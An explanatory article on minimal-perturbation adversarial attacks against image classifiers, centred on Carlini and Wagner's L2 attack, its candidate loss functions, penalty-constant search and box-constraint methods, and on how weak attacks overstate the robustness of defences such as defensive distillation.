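# Minimal-perturbation adversarial attacks on neural networks, and whether defensive distillation resists them

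## Background: adversarial examples and the smallest perturbation that changes a label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. The input is usually an image, and a neural network labels the original correctly but mislabels a near-identical copy. The problem is older than deep learning, since spammers in 2004 could already defeat linear spam filters by adding innocuous words to their messages. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term for deep networks. Part of the paper compares adversarial perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations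 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, computed by an optimiser for a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

A minimal-perturbation attack searches for the smallest change to an input that changes the label a classifier gives it. The size of that change measures the classifier's robustness, but a weak search can overstate it. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2015, appeared to stop nearly all attacks until Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested it with stronger ones in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

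### Classifiers and input gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to a label. A grey-scale image of h by w pixels is a vector x of n = h·w numbers between 0 and 1; a colour image has three numbers per pixel. From x the network computes one score per class, and these scores are the logits, Z(x). The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

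The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is the first class.

Training usually measures error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the same backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel becomes brighter.

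Computing this gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network's architecture and weights. Carlini and Wagner consider it conservative and realistic to assume that an attacker has this access. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can train a substitute network on those outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images on the original.

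### Targets and distances

An untargeted attack succeeds when the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class t. For a correctly classified image, the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of all the targeted ones, so an evaluator can find it by targeting each wrong class in turn and keeping the smallest perturbation. A single untargeted search takes less computation but, according to Carlini and Wagner, is often less accurate. Their experiments are all targeted, and they report results for the easiest target class, the hardest one, and one chosen at random.

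"Smallest" depends on how one measures the perturbation δ, the difference between the changed image and the original. Four distances are in common use:

- L0 is the number of changed coordinates. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel with changes in all three channels counts once.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares.
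- L∞ is the largest single change.

The L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances can differ widely for the same perturbation. Changing one grey-scale pixel from black (0) to white (1) gives a distance of 1 under all four. But changing 100 pixels by 0.01 each gives an L0 distance of 100, an L1 distance of 1, an L2 distance of 0.1 and an L∞ distance of 0.01.

### The minimum-norm and the fixed-budget problem

For an image x with correct label y, a minimum-norm attack addresses the following problem:

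minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the Lp distance. The last condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel within its valid range so that the result is still an image. In the targeted version, C(x + δ) = t replaces the first condition. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem for L2 distance. They found it too hard to solve exactly, so they moved the label condition into the objective as a penalty.

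A fixed-budget attack starts from a permitted size ε and searches within it for the input on which the network does worst, L being the loss:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Both problems are ways of balancing the same two conflicting aims, a small perturbation and a confident misclassification. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that a smaller perturbation makes the misclassification less confident.

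The two standard fixed-budget attacks both follow the sign of the input gradient. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, it gave a simple softmax classifier a 99.9% error rate on MNIST. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget after each one. For L∞ distance, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that other methods using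 only gradients would not do much better, but accepted that isolated points of much higher loss might exist.

A fixed-budget attack tests whether each image can be misclassified within one budget ε, so testing another ε requires a new run. A minimum-norm attack gives the size of the smallest perturbation it finds that changes each image's label. Croce and Hein (2019) stress in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that a single run therefore gives the accuracy under attack at every threshold. If the distances for four images are 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.30, two images remain correctly classified at a budget of 0.1 and one at 0.2. The evaluator can choose the budget after the run, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) also notes. Plotting the share of images still correctly classified against the budget gives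 a robustness curve.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the minimum-norm problem has an exact solution. Suppose an image x has two pixels and the sign of the score f(x) = w·x + b determines its label. If w = (3, 4), b = −3.4 and x = (0.9, 0.8), then f(x) = 2.7 + 3.2 − 3.4 = 2.5. The boundary between the two labels is the line f = 0, so a perturbation δ must lower the score by 2.5 to reach it, which means w·δ = −2.5.

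How far one must go depends on how much each unit of distance can lower the score:

- One unit of L2 distance lowers the score most when the change points directly against w, and then by the length of w, √(9 + 16) = 5.
- One unit of L∞ distance allows both pixels to move by 1 at the same time, which lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7.
- One unit of L1 distance is best spent entirely on the pixel with the largest weight, which lowers the score by 4.

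| Distance | Calculation | Minimum | Perturbation δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.5 / 5 | 0.5 | (−0.3, −0.4) |
| L∞ | 2.5 / 7 | about 0.36 | (−0.36, −0.36) |
| L1 | 2.5 / 4 | 0.625 | (0, −0.625) |
| L0 | count of pixels | 1 | (0, −0.625) or (−0.83, 0) |

In general, the Lp distance to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm, so L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. By Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ. A perturbation δ that reaches the boundary must satisfy w·δ = −f(x), so its Lp norm must be at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, and the perturbations in the table show that this size is enough. The rule does not apply to L0, which is a count and not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged.

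The classes tie on the boundary, where the score is zero, so an attack must go slightly past it to change the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 for this reason. The box constraint can also change the minimum perturbation. With x = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is again 2.5, but the second pixel can fall only by 0.5, which lowers the score by 2. The first pixel must lower it by the remaining 0.5, so the L0 minimum rises to 2 and the L1 minimum to about 0.67, while the L2 and L∞ minima stay the same.

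The L∞ case also explains why tiny changes can be so effective in large images. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that if a linear model has n weights with average magnitude m, changing every pixel by ε can shift the score by up to ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and an average weight magnitude of 0.1, a change of 0.01 per pixel can move the score by 0.78. For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method produces this maximum shift. On a logistic regression model that separated threes from sevens with 1.6% error, a step of 0.25 raised the error to 99%. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because common designs behave almost linearly over short distances.

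### Upper and lower bounds

A network's boundary bends over longer distances, so the closed formula no longer holds. Croce and Hein describe the minimum-norm problem for networks as non-convex and NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. In practice, attacks use heuristic search, and the perturbation they find may not be the smallest.

The minimum-norm problem is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label and keeps the image valid, so any such perturbation an attack finds gives an upper bound on the minimum. If an attack finds one at a distance of 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 or less, but the attack does not establish how much less. An attack that finds nothing gives no bound. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adversarial Frontiers* that evaluations with a weak attack overestimate robustness, and that high accuracy under attack may come from a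 strong defence or from a poor search.

Estimates of a network's robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the average perturbation that different attacks needed on the same networks, relative to the length of the image vector. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, their own method gave 0.2 and the fast gradient sign method gave 1.0, so the network looked five times as robust under the weaker attack. For a network trained on the larger photographs of ImageNet, the gap was about thirteenfold. Part of the gap arose because the fast gradient sign method is designed for L∞ distance, while the comparison used L2 and a single ε for all images. Even so, an evaluator who had only that method would have overestimated the networks' robustness.

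A lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a label requires a proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a certificate as a mathematical proof that no perturbation in a specified set changes the prediction. The proof does not depend on the results of any attack. If a certificate covers every perturbation up to 0.02 and an attack succeeds at 0.05, the minimum lies between the two.

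*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) found the smallest perturbations, to within 0.001, for a small network with about 20,000 weights that classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. It used Reluplex, a verification program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one. Each search started from the distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack had reached and repeatedly halved the interval that could contain the minimum, until it was narrower than 0.001. Of 90 targeted searches under L∞ distance, 38 finished. In those 38, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the average minimum was 0.038. The minimum was about 12% smaller than the attack's distance, averaged over the cases.

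This is good evidence that a strong attack can come close to the minimum, but it has limits. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. The searches that finished were the ones with shorter distances, and the attack's average distance over all 90 cases was 0.063. The method also does not scale, since sound verification at the time could handle only networks of a few hundred nodes.

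### Pixel distances and what people notice

The distances in these definitions are a poor proxy for how much change a person would see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples: rotating or shifting a picture slightly is almost invisible but produces a large Lp distance, while removing a few important edges changes what people see but produces only a small Lp distance.

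Images perturbed under the same L∞ budget can also differ in how altered they look. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants looked at 40 images from four attack methods, all with a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method and only about 30% from each of two others. Because each participant had to choose exactly half the images, these figures rank the methods but don't measure how likely a viewer is to notice an alteration unprompted. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, avoids the word "imperceptible" even for its smallest budget of 8/255.

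Based on human experiments, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) warns against defining a "small change" by pixel norms or by any of three alternatives, including structural similarity and distances between a deep network's internal representations. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, half of them because earlier papers did. Carlini and Wagner take no position on which distance is best. They use L0, L2 and L∞ because most earlier attacks used one of these, and because the case for defensive distillation relied on two of them.

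## Turning the change of label into something that can be minimised

The condition "the network must give label t" is hard for an optimiser to use because the label stays the same as a pixel brightens, then switches abruptly when the image crosses a boundary. The label's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary. Gradient methods need a quantity that falls steadily as the image approaches class t, so an attack has to replace the label with such a quantity.

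Szegedy and colleagues used the loss from training, typically the cross-entropy. For an image x, a perturbation r and a target class t, they solved

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, t) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and can hold every variable within bounds. A line search around the optimiser varies the constant c. Each value of c requires a new optimisation, and the attacker keeps the closest image that the network labels t. This is the L-BFGS attack, and it produced a very close adversarial example for every image that they tried, on every network they studied. On AlexNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065.

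In this objective, c multiplies the distance. Lowering c makes the target class easier to reach but the perturbation larger, so the largest c for which the attack still succeeds gives the smallest perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the "minimum" c, which appears to be a slip. Carlini and Wagner restate the attack as a search for the c that gives the closest adversarial example. They also write the distance as a squared L2 norm, where the original has |r|.

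In their own attacks, Carlini and Wagner multiply the misclassification term by c, so a larger c gives misclassification more weight. Putting the weight on the distance instead is equivalent, because the whole objective can be divided by that weight. For example, a weight of 0.1 on the distance has the same effect as a weight of 10 on the misclassification term.

### Seven candidate functions

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty form but questioned the use of cross-entropy. They looked for a function f that is zero or less when the label has changed and positive otherwise. With D for the distance, the problem becomes

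minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

They compared seven candidates, written in untargeted form in the first version of their paper. One uses cross-entropy (f1), four use the softmax probabilities F (f2 to f5), and two use the logits Z (f6 and f7). Several contain a hinge, (e)⁺, which is the larger of e and 0. Once the label has changed, the hinge is 0, so the optimiser cannot lower it by moving further. Others contain softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)), a smooth curve that resembles the hinge but never reaches 0.

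The test used 1,000 random MNIST images. For each image and function, a binary search tried 20 values of c, and Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each variable, took 10,000 steps for each value. Carlini and Wagner ran the test with each of three ways of keeping pixels in range, and the table gives the results for the one they call change of variables. Here y is the correct class, and each maximum runs over the other classes.

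| Function | Formula | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − loss(x′, y) | 2.03 | 100% |
| f2 | (F_y − max Fᵢ)⁺ | 1.34 | 78% |
| f3 | softplus(F_y − max Fᵢ) − log 2 | 1.33 | 53% |
| f4 | (F_y − 0.5)⁺ | 1.58 | 73% |
| f5 | −log(2 − 2F_y) | 1.11 | 100% |
| f6 | (Z_y − max Zᵢ)⁺ | 1.11 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(Z_y − max Zᵢ) − log 2 | 1.13 | 100% |

The averages cover only successful attacks. This makes f2, f3 and f4 look better than they are, because their averages leave out the images on which they failed, which are probably the harder ones. Among the functions that always succeeded, f5, f6 and f7 needed perturbations of nearly the same length, and f1 needed perturbations about 1.8 times as long. Carlini and Wagner describe a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst functions, which is more than these average distances support. They also observe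 that cross-entropy, the worst performer, was the loss most often suggested in earlier work.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Some of the formulas do not meet the requirement that f reach zero when the label changes. With natural logarithms, f1 reaches zero when F_y falls to 1/e, or about 0.37. If F_y is 0.4 and the only other class has probability 0.6, the label has already changed, yet f1 is still positive. Replacing the constant 1 with log 2, or using base-2 logarithms, would move the zero to F_y = 0.5.

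Even 0.5 is the right threshold only for two classes. If three classes have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the first is still the label, but f4 is already zero and f5 is negative. An attack with f4 can therefore stop just before the boundary. The constant in f1 does less harm because it doesn't change the gradient. It matters only if the attacker uses the sign of f1 to decide whether the attack has succeeded.

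In a later version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner rewrite the functions for a target class t and introduce two worse errors. They give f1 as −loss(x′, t) + 1, but minimising this would raise the loss for t and so move the image away from the target. They give f5 as −log(2F_t − 2), but F_t is never above 1, so this would be the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The natural repairs are loss(x′, t) − log 2 for f1 and −log(2F_t) for f5. These are the same function, because the loss for t is −log F_t. Carlini and Wagner therefore cannot have run both as separate candidates, and the printed formulas do not show what they ran instead.

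The function they adopted, f6, is correct in both versions. Its targeted form is

f6(x′) = (max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)_t)⁺

If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the third class is the target, f6 is 2, because the target's logit is 2 below the largest. f6 reaches zero when the target's logit equals the largest of the other logits.

### Why the logit margin gives closer examples

In the untargeted form of f6, the quantity inside the hinge is the margin of the correct class, m = Z_y − max Zᵢ. With only two classes, F_y = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), so all seven functions depend only on m. The table compares their slopes for a confidently classified image (m = 14), at the boundary (m = 0), and for an image equally far on the wrong side (m = −14). For the hinge functions, the slope given at the boundary is the one on the original image's side, where m > 0.

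| Function | Slope at m = 14 | Slope at the boundary | Slope at m = −14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.0000008 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| f2 | 0.0000017 | 0.5 | 0 |
| f3 | 0.0000012 | 0.25 | 0.0000004 |
| f4 | 0.0000008 | 0.25 | 0 |
| f5 and f7 | about 1 | 0.5 | 0.0000008 |
| f6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A fixed constant c works well only if the misclassification term and the distance term stay comparable all the way from the original image to the adversarial example. This is impossible when the misclassification term uses the probabilities, because they hardly respond to changes in the image at first and then change quickly. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

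Suppose D is the plain L2 norm, which rises by 1 for every unit of distance. Gradient descent can then leave the original image only if c times the gradient of f exceeds 1. This requires a c of more than 2²⁰, or about a million, at the start, but near the boundary a c of 2 would be enough. If c is large enough for the start, the distance term has almost no influence near the boundary, and the optimiser reduces f by the quickest route even if another route would give a smaller perturbation. The slope of f6 is the same from the original image to the boundary, so one value of c can work throughout.

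The test result for f5 also fits this account, even though f5 uses probabilities. With two classes, −log(2 − 2F_y) equals softplus(m) − log 2, which is f7. A loss that uses probabilities can therefore work well, provided its slope does not vanish at the original image.

The poor result for f1 has a second cause. Its slope stays close to 1 beyond the boundary, and log F_y has no lower limit, so a larger perturbation can keep reducing the objective after the label has changed. In the first version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner attribute adversarial examples that are "very strong, but very distant" to this. Their explanation fits the long distances in the test better than the small initial gradient does. The slopes of f2, f3 and f4 are about as small at the start, but those functions failed on 22% to 47% of images, while f1 failed on none.

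The small initial gradient is also particular to untargeted cross-entropy. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, explain that a trained network often gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, so the cross-entropy starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search. This makes it hard to choose a step size.

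By contrast, the gradient of targeted cross-entropy starts large and shrinks only as the target class's probability rises. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives this gradient as a sum of differences between the target class and every other class, each weighted by the other class's probability. At the original image, nearly all the weight falls on the correct class, so the gradient is about as large as that of the margin. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the start is therefore not a reason to reject targeted cross-entropy with the correct sign.

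### Cross-entropy and margin in other attacks

*MMA Training* (2018), which trains networks to have larger margins, smooths the margin by replacing the maximum over the other classes' scores with a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. The gradient of this soft margin points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy but differs in length. An attack can therefore still use cross-entropy if it removes the differences in length. Rony and colleagues do this in their attack by rescaling every gradient to length 1 and controlling the distance separately.

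The gradient of the logit margin jumps whenever a different class becomes the strongest competitor. *MMA Training* reports that this made the gradients unstable, and uses cross-entropy in training instead. The jumps seem to have done little harm in Carlini and Wagner's test, where f5, which smooths over the competing classes, and f6, which does not, both had an average distance of 1.11.

The choice of loss can also matter when the budget is fixed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) compares the two losses in projected gradient descent against one published defence. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the logit margin. The paper's explanation is again scale, since the cross-entropy gradient could vary in size by several orders of magnitude, while the margin gradient tended to stay within one order of magnitude.

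*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), however, proposes a margin between probabilities for fixed-budget attacks, which closely resembles f2. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a fixed-budget attack has no distance term to balance against the loss, and an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient ignores the gradient's length unless the gradient rounds to zero. The same paper points out that the logit margin is the sum of a targeted and an untargeted cross-entropy. This holds because log Fᵢ equals Zᵢ minus a normalising term that all classes share, which cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities.

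Cross-entropy also limits attackers who want a confident misclassification. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), attacks based on it cannot push the logits of an adversarial example beyond a certain level, while attacks based on logits can. *Logit Margin Matters* seeks larger margins because they may help an adversarial example fool other networks too. A search for the smallest perturbation does not need a large margin past the boundary. At least one later minimum-norm attack still uses the logit loss by default, and *HO-FMN* (2024) extends that attack by making the loss an adjustable setting.

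### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that a perturbation is a single number δ and that the margin of the correct class is 2 − 4δ. The label changes at δ = 0.5, which is the true minimum. With squared distance and the hinge, the attack minimises

δ² + c·(2 − 4δ)⁺

When δ is below 0.5, the derivative is 2δ − 4c, so the objective falls until δ reaches 2c. If c is less than 0.25, the search stops there, short of the boundary. For every c of 0.25 or more, the minimum is at exactly δ = 0.5, because the objective falls until that point and rises beyond it, where the hinge is zero and only δ² is left.

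Replacing the hinge with softplus, log(1 + exp(2 − 4δ)), changes the derivative to 2δ − 4c/(1 + exp(4δ − 2)). At δ = 0.5 this is 1 − 2c, which is zero only if c = 0.5. A smaller c leaves the label unchanged, and a larger c makes the perturbation larger than necessary.

| c | Minimum with hinge | Minimum with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
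| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

This is an instance of a general result in optimisation. *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (2025) recalls that, for the convex problems it studies, hinge penalties give a solution to the original constrained problem if the constant is large enough. Various smooth penalties lack this property.

### Are the two problems equivalent?

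Carlini and Wagner call the penalty problem and the constrained problem equivalent, meaning that for some c > 0 both have the same optimal solution. This holds in the example, for a wide range of constants with the hinge and for a single constant with softplus, but it is too strong as a general claim.

With softplus, the claim can fail because the penalty keeps falling as the margin drops beyond the boundary. Suppose the margin is 1 − 2δ up to δ = 0.6, then falls steeply to −4.2 at δ = 0.8 and stays there. The true minimum is again 0.5. The derivative of the penalty objective is zero at 0.5 only for c = 1, but the objective is then about 0.94 at δ = 0.5 and 0.65 at δ = 0.8, so no constant makes 0.5 the best point. The steep fall doesn't affect the hinge, which is zero everywhere beyond the boundary, so the hinge gives exactly 0.5 for every c of at least 0.5.

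The hinge can also fail if the margin flattens as it nears zero. With a margin of (0.5 − δ)³, the label still changes at 0.5, but the penalty's slope is zero there and the slope of δ² is not. The minimum therefore lies slightly below 0.5 for any finite c. It is about 0.45 at c = 100, and approaches 0.5 only as c grows without limit. Carlini and Wagner's separate remark about f6, that the constrained optimum also solves the penalty problem as c tends to infinity, still holds in this limit.

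Even when the two problems share an optimal solution, gradient descent may not reach it. If the margin is 14 − 28δ, the boundary is still at 0.5 but the network is much more confident. With f4 and any c above about 0.5, the lowest point of the penalty objective is the correct one, δ = 0.5. But the slope of f4 is so small near the original image that the objective also has a local minimum close to δ = 0, and gradient descent with small steps stops there unless c exceeds about 1,130. An evaluator who used f4 with c = 100 would wrongly conclude that there was no adversarial example near this image. With f6, the search on the same network reaches 0.5 for every c of at least 1/28, or about 0.036.

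In a real network the margin is a non-convex function of the pixels, so minimising f6 can also end in a local minimum. Szegedy and colleagues said their own penalty method would be exact for convex losses but is approximate for neural networks. The same limit applies to Carlini and Wagner's version, where gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation even with the best possible c.

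### Choosing the penalty constant

The hinge works only if c is large enough, and the threshold depends on the image. If the margin is a − bδ and the distance is squared, the derivative at the boundary gives a threshold of c = 2a/b². With a = 2 and b = 4 this is 0.25, as in the example. Images need a larger c if their margin is large or responds weakly to changes. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every label unchanged and lowers the threshold by a factor of 100. The probability gradients at a confidently classified image, however, can vanish altogether, as happens in distilled networks.

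The best constant varies widely in practice. When Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST with nine search steps per image, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Attacks on networks trained on adversarial examples often needed larger constants than attacks on ordinary networks. A single c for the whole dataset would leave some images correctly classified and give others needlessly large perturbations.

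In the one-dimensional example, any constant above the threshold gives the same answer. In a network, a very large c makes the optimiser's first steps follow whatever direction reduces f fastest, and it may end in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c for which the final image satisfies f ≤ 0, found by a modified binary search.

A plain binary search keeps two constants, one that failed and one that succeeded, and tries a value between them. If the attack succeeds, the new value becomes the upper limit; if it fails, it becomes the lower limit. In the softplus example, a search starting between 0 and 1 succeeds at 0.5, fails at 0.25 and 0.375, and then approaches 0.5 from below. With enough steps, it can therefore find the one constant that gives the smallest successful perturbation. However, an error in c changes the distance. A constant of 0.6 gives a perturbation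 of about 0.55, which is 9% too large. With the hinge, the same error has no effect on the distance. The 20 search steps in the comparison of the seven functions may help explain why f7 did almost as well as f6.

To check their rule, Carlini and Wagner ran f2 with values of c from 0.01 to 1,000,000. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 1, gave stable results from 1 to 100, and became less effective above 100. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of that reached with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. These figures measure only how much distance the rule for choosing c adds, and don't include any error that gradient descent makes at every value of c.

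The search also multiplies the computation the attack needs, because every new constant requires another full optimisation. Carlini and Wagner report that Adam came within 95% of the optimum in its first 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, but they ran all 10,000 steps each time. Rony and colleagues consider the search for c the main practical difficulty of penalty methods, which they say also typically converge slowly. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) replaces the fixed penalty with an augmented Lagrangian, which combines squared penalties with multipliers that the method estimates as it runs.

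## Keeping the image valid, and the complete L2 attack

A step that brings an image closer to the target class can also push a pixel below 0 or above 1, which makes the image invalid. The L-BFGS version that Szegedy and colleagues used keeps pixels within these bounds, but most optimisers don't support bounds. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three gave perturbations of the same quality, but Adam converged much faster. To use Adam, they had to build the bounds, known as a box constraint, into the attack.

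### Projection, clipping in the objective, and change of variable

The simplest method is projection, which takes a gradient step and then clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. This can disturb an optimiser with momentum, which carries part of its velocity over to the next step, because clipping changes the pixel but not the stored velocity. Suppose a pixel is at 0, the optimiser keeps 90% of its velocity at each step, and the gradient has been adding −0.01 per step. The velocity has then built up to −0.1. If the gradient reverses, the velocity stays negative for six more steps, and the pixel leaves 0 only on the seventh.

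Another method clips inside the objective, replacing f(x + δ) with f(clip(x + δ)). The variables can leave the valid range, but the network receives a clipped copy. If a pixel's variable reaches 1.3, the network receives 1, as it would at 1.2 or 1.4. The derivative of the clipped f is therefore zero for that pixel, even if a value below 1 would help the attack. The distance term can still pull the pixel back towards its original value if it uses the unclipped δ, as Carlini and Wagner's formula implies. If an implementation clips the distance as well, that term's derivative is also zero and nothing moves the pixel back.

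For their own attack, Carlini and Wagner chose a change of variable. The attack optimises an unrestricted number w for each pixel and computes the pixel's value from it:

x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid pixel. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed form of clipping in the objective that keeps the optimizer from getting stuck at the extremes. However, the curve is very flat there. At pixel value p, the slope with respect to w is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for mid-grey, about 0.02 for p = 0.01 and about 0.002 for p = 0.001.

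### Exactly black pixels

A pixel of exactly 0 requires tanh(w) = −1, which no finite w can give. Such pixels are common in MNIST, where most of the background is exactly black. Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem by scaling with a factor slightly larger than 1/2. In *l2_attack.py*, Carlini (2016) stores pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 and multiplies them by 1.999999 instead of 2 before applying arctanh, the inverse of tanh. A black pixel then starts at w ≈ −7.6. Another implementation, *attack cw*, rescales pixels to between −1 and 1 and multiplies them by 0.999999, which gives w ≈ −7.25.

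In Carlini's version, the starting value differs from true black by only 0.00000025. But the slope at that point is 5 × 10⁻⁷, a million times smaller than at mid-grey, so plain gradient descent would hardly move the pixel. Adam works better because it divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which makes its steps in w roughly as large as the learning rate. At Carlini's learning rate of 0.01, a black pixel still needs hundreds of steps to reach mid-grey, and after 100 steps it has moved by well under one grey level.

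The delay matters little in a run of 10,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner started from an all-black image and produced adversarial examples for every other digit class. Short runs need a larger learning rate. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) ran the attack with only 20 steps for each value of c. After testing several settings, they chose learning rates of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.01 on ImageNet. They don't explain the difference, but the black MNIST background may account for part of it.

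### The measured difference

In the later version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner compare the three methods using targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images. With f6, the hinge on the logit margin, every attack succeeded. The table gives the average L2 distances as printed.

| Target class | Change of variable | Clipping in the objective | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
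| Random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Projection and change of variable differ by less than 3% in every row, and projection is slightly better for random and hard targets. The tanh substitution was therefore not necessary. All the runs used Adam, so the disturbance from momentum did no measurable harm. Clipping in the objective was 12% to 24% worse than change of variable.

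These figures may be squared distances. For the complete attack on MNIST, the same paper reports averages of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 for the three kinds of target, close to the square roots of the first column (1.39, 1.86 and 2.46). If the figures are squared, the increase in distance from clipping in the objective is about half as large, and the gap between the other two methods is also smaller.

The box method matters more when the objective is poor. With f2, which uses probabilities, attacks on random targets succeeded 44% of the time with change of variable, 63% with clipping in the objective and 74% with projection. Change of variable probably did worst because the small slope of tanh multiplies a probability gradient that is already close to zero.

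### Did later attacks return to projection?

Many later attacks returned to projected gradient descent. Rony and colleagues clip every pixel to the valid range at the end of each iteration. Their attack takes plain gradient steps, so there is no momentum for the clipping to disrupt. The attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* is also a form of projected gradient descent. But *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) kept the tanh substitution.

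Clipping at the end can also make a step calculated without the box constraint fall short of the boundary. In the linear example with x = (0.5, 0.5), clipping the shortest unconstrained L1 perturbation leaves the score at 0.5 instead of zero. Croce and Hein instead look for the nearest point on the linearised boundary that is inside the box, which in the example means lowering both pixels. If there is no such point, their method moves to the corner of the box closest to the linearised boundary. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) had already included the box in the linearised problem, and used the resulting upper bounds to check how tight its proven lower bounds were.

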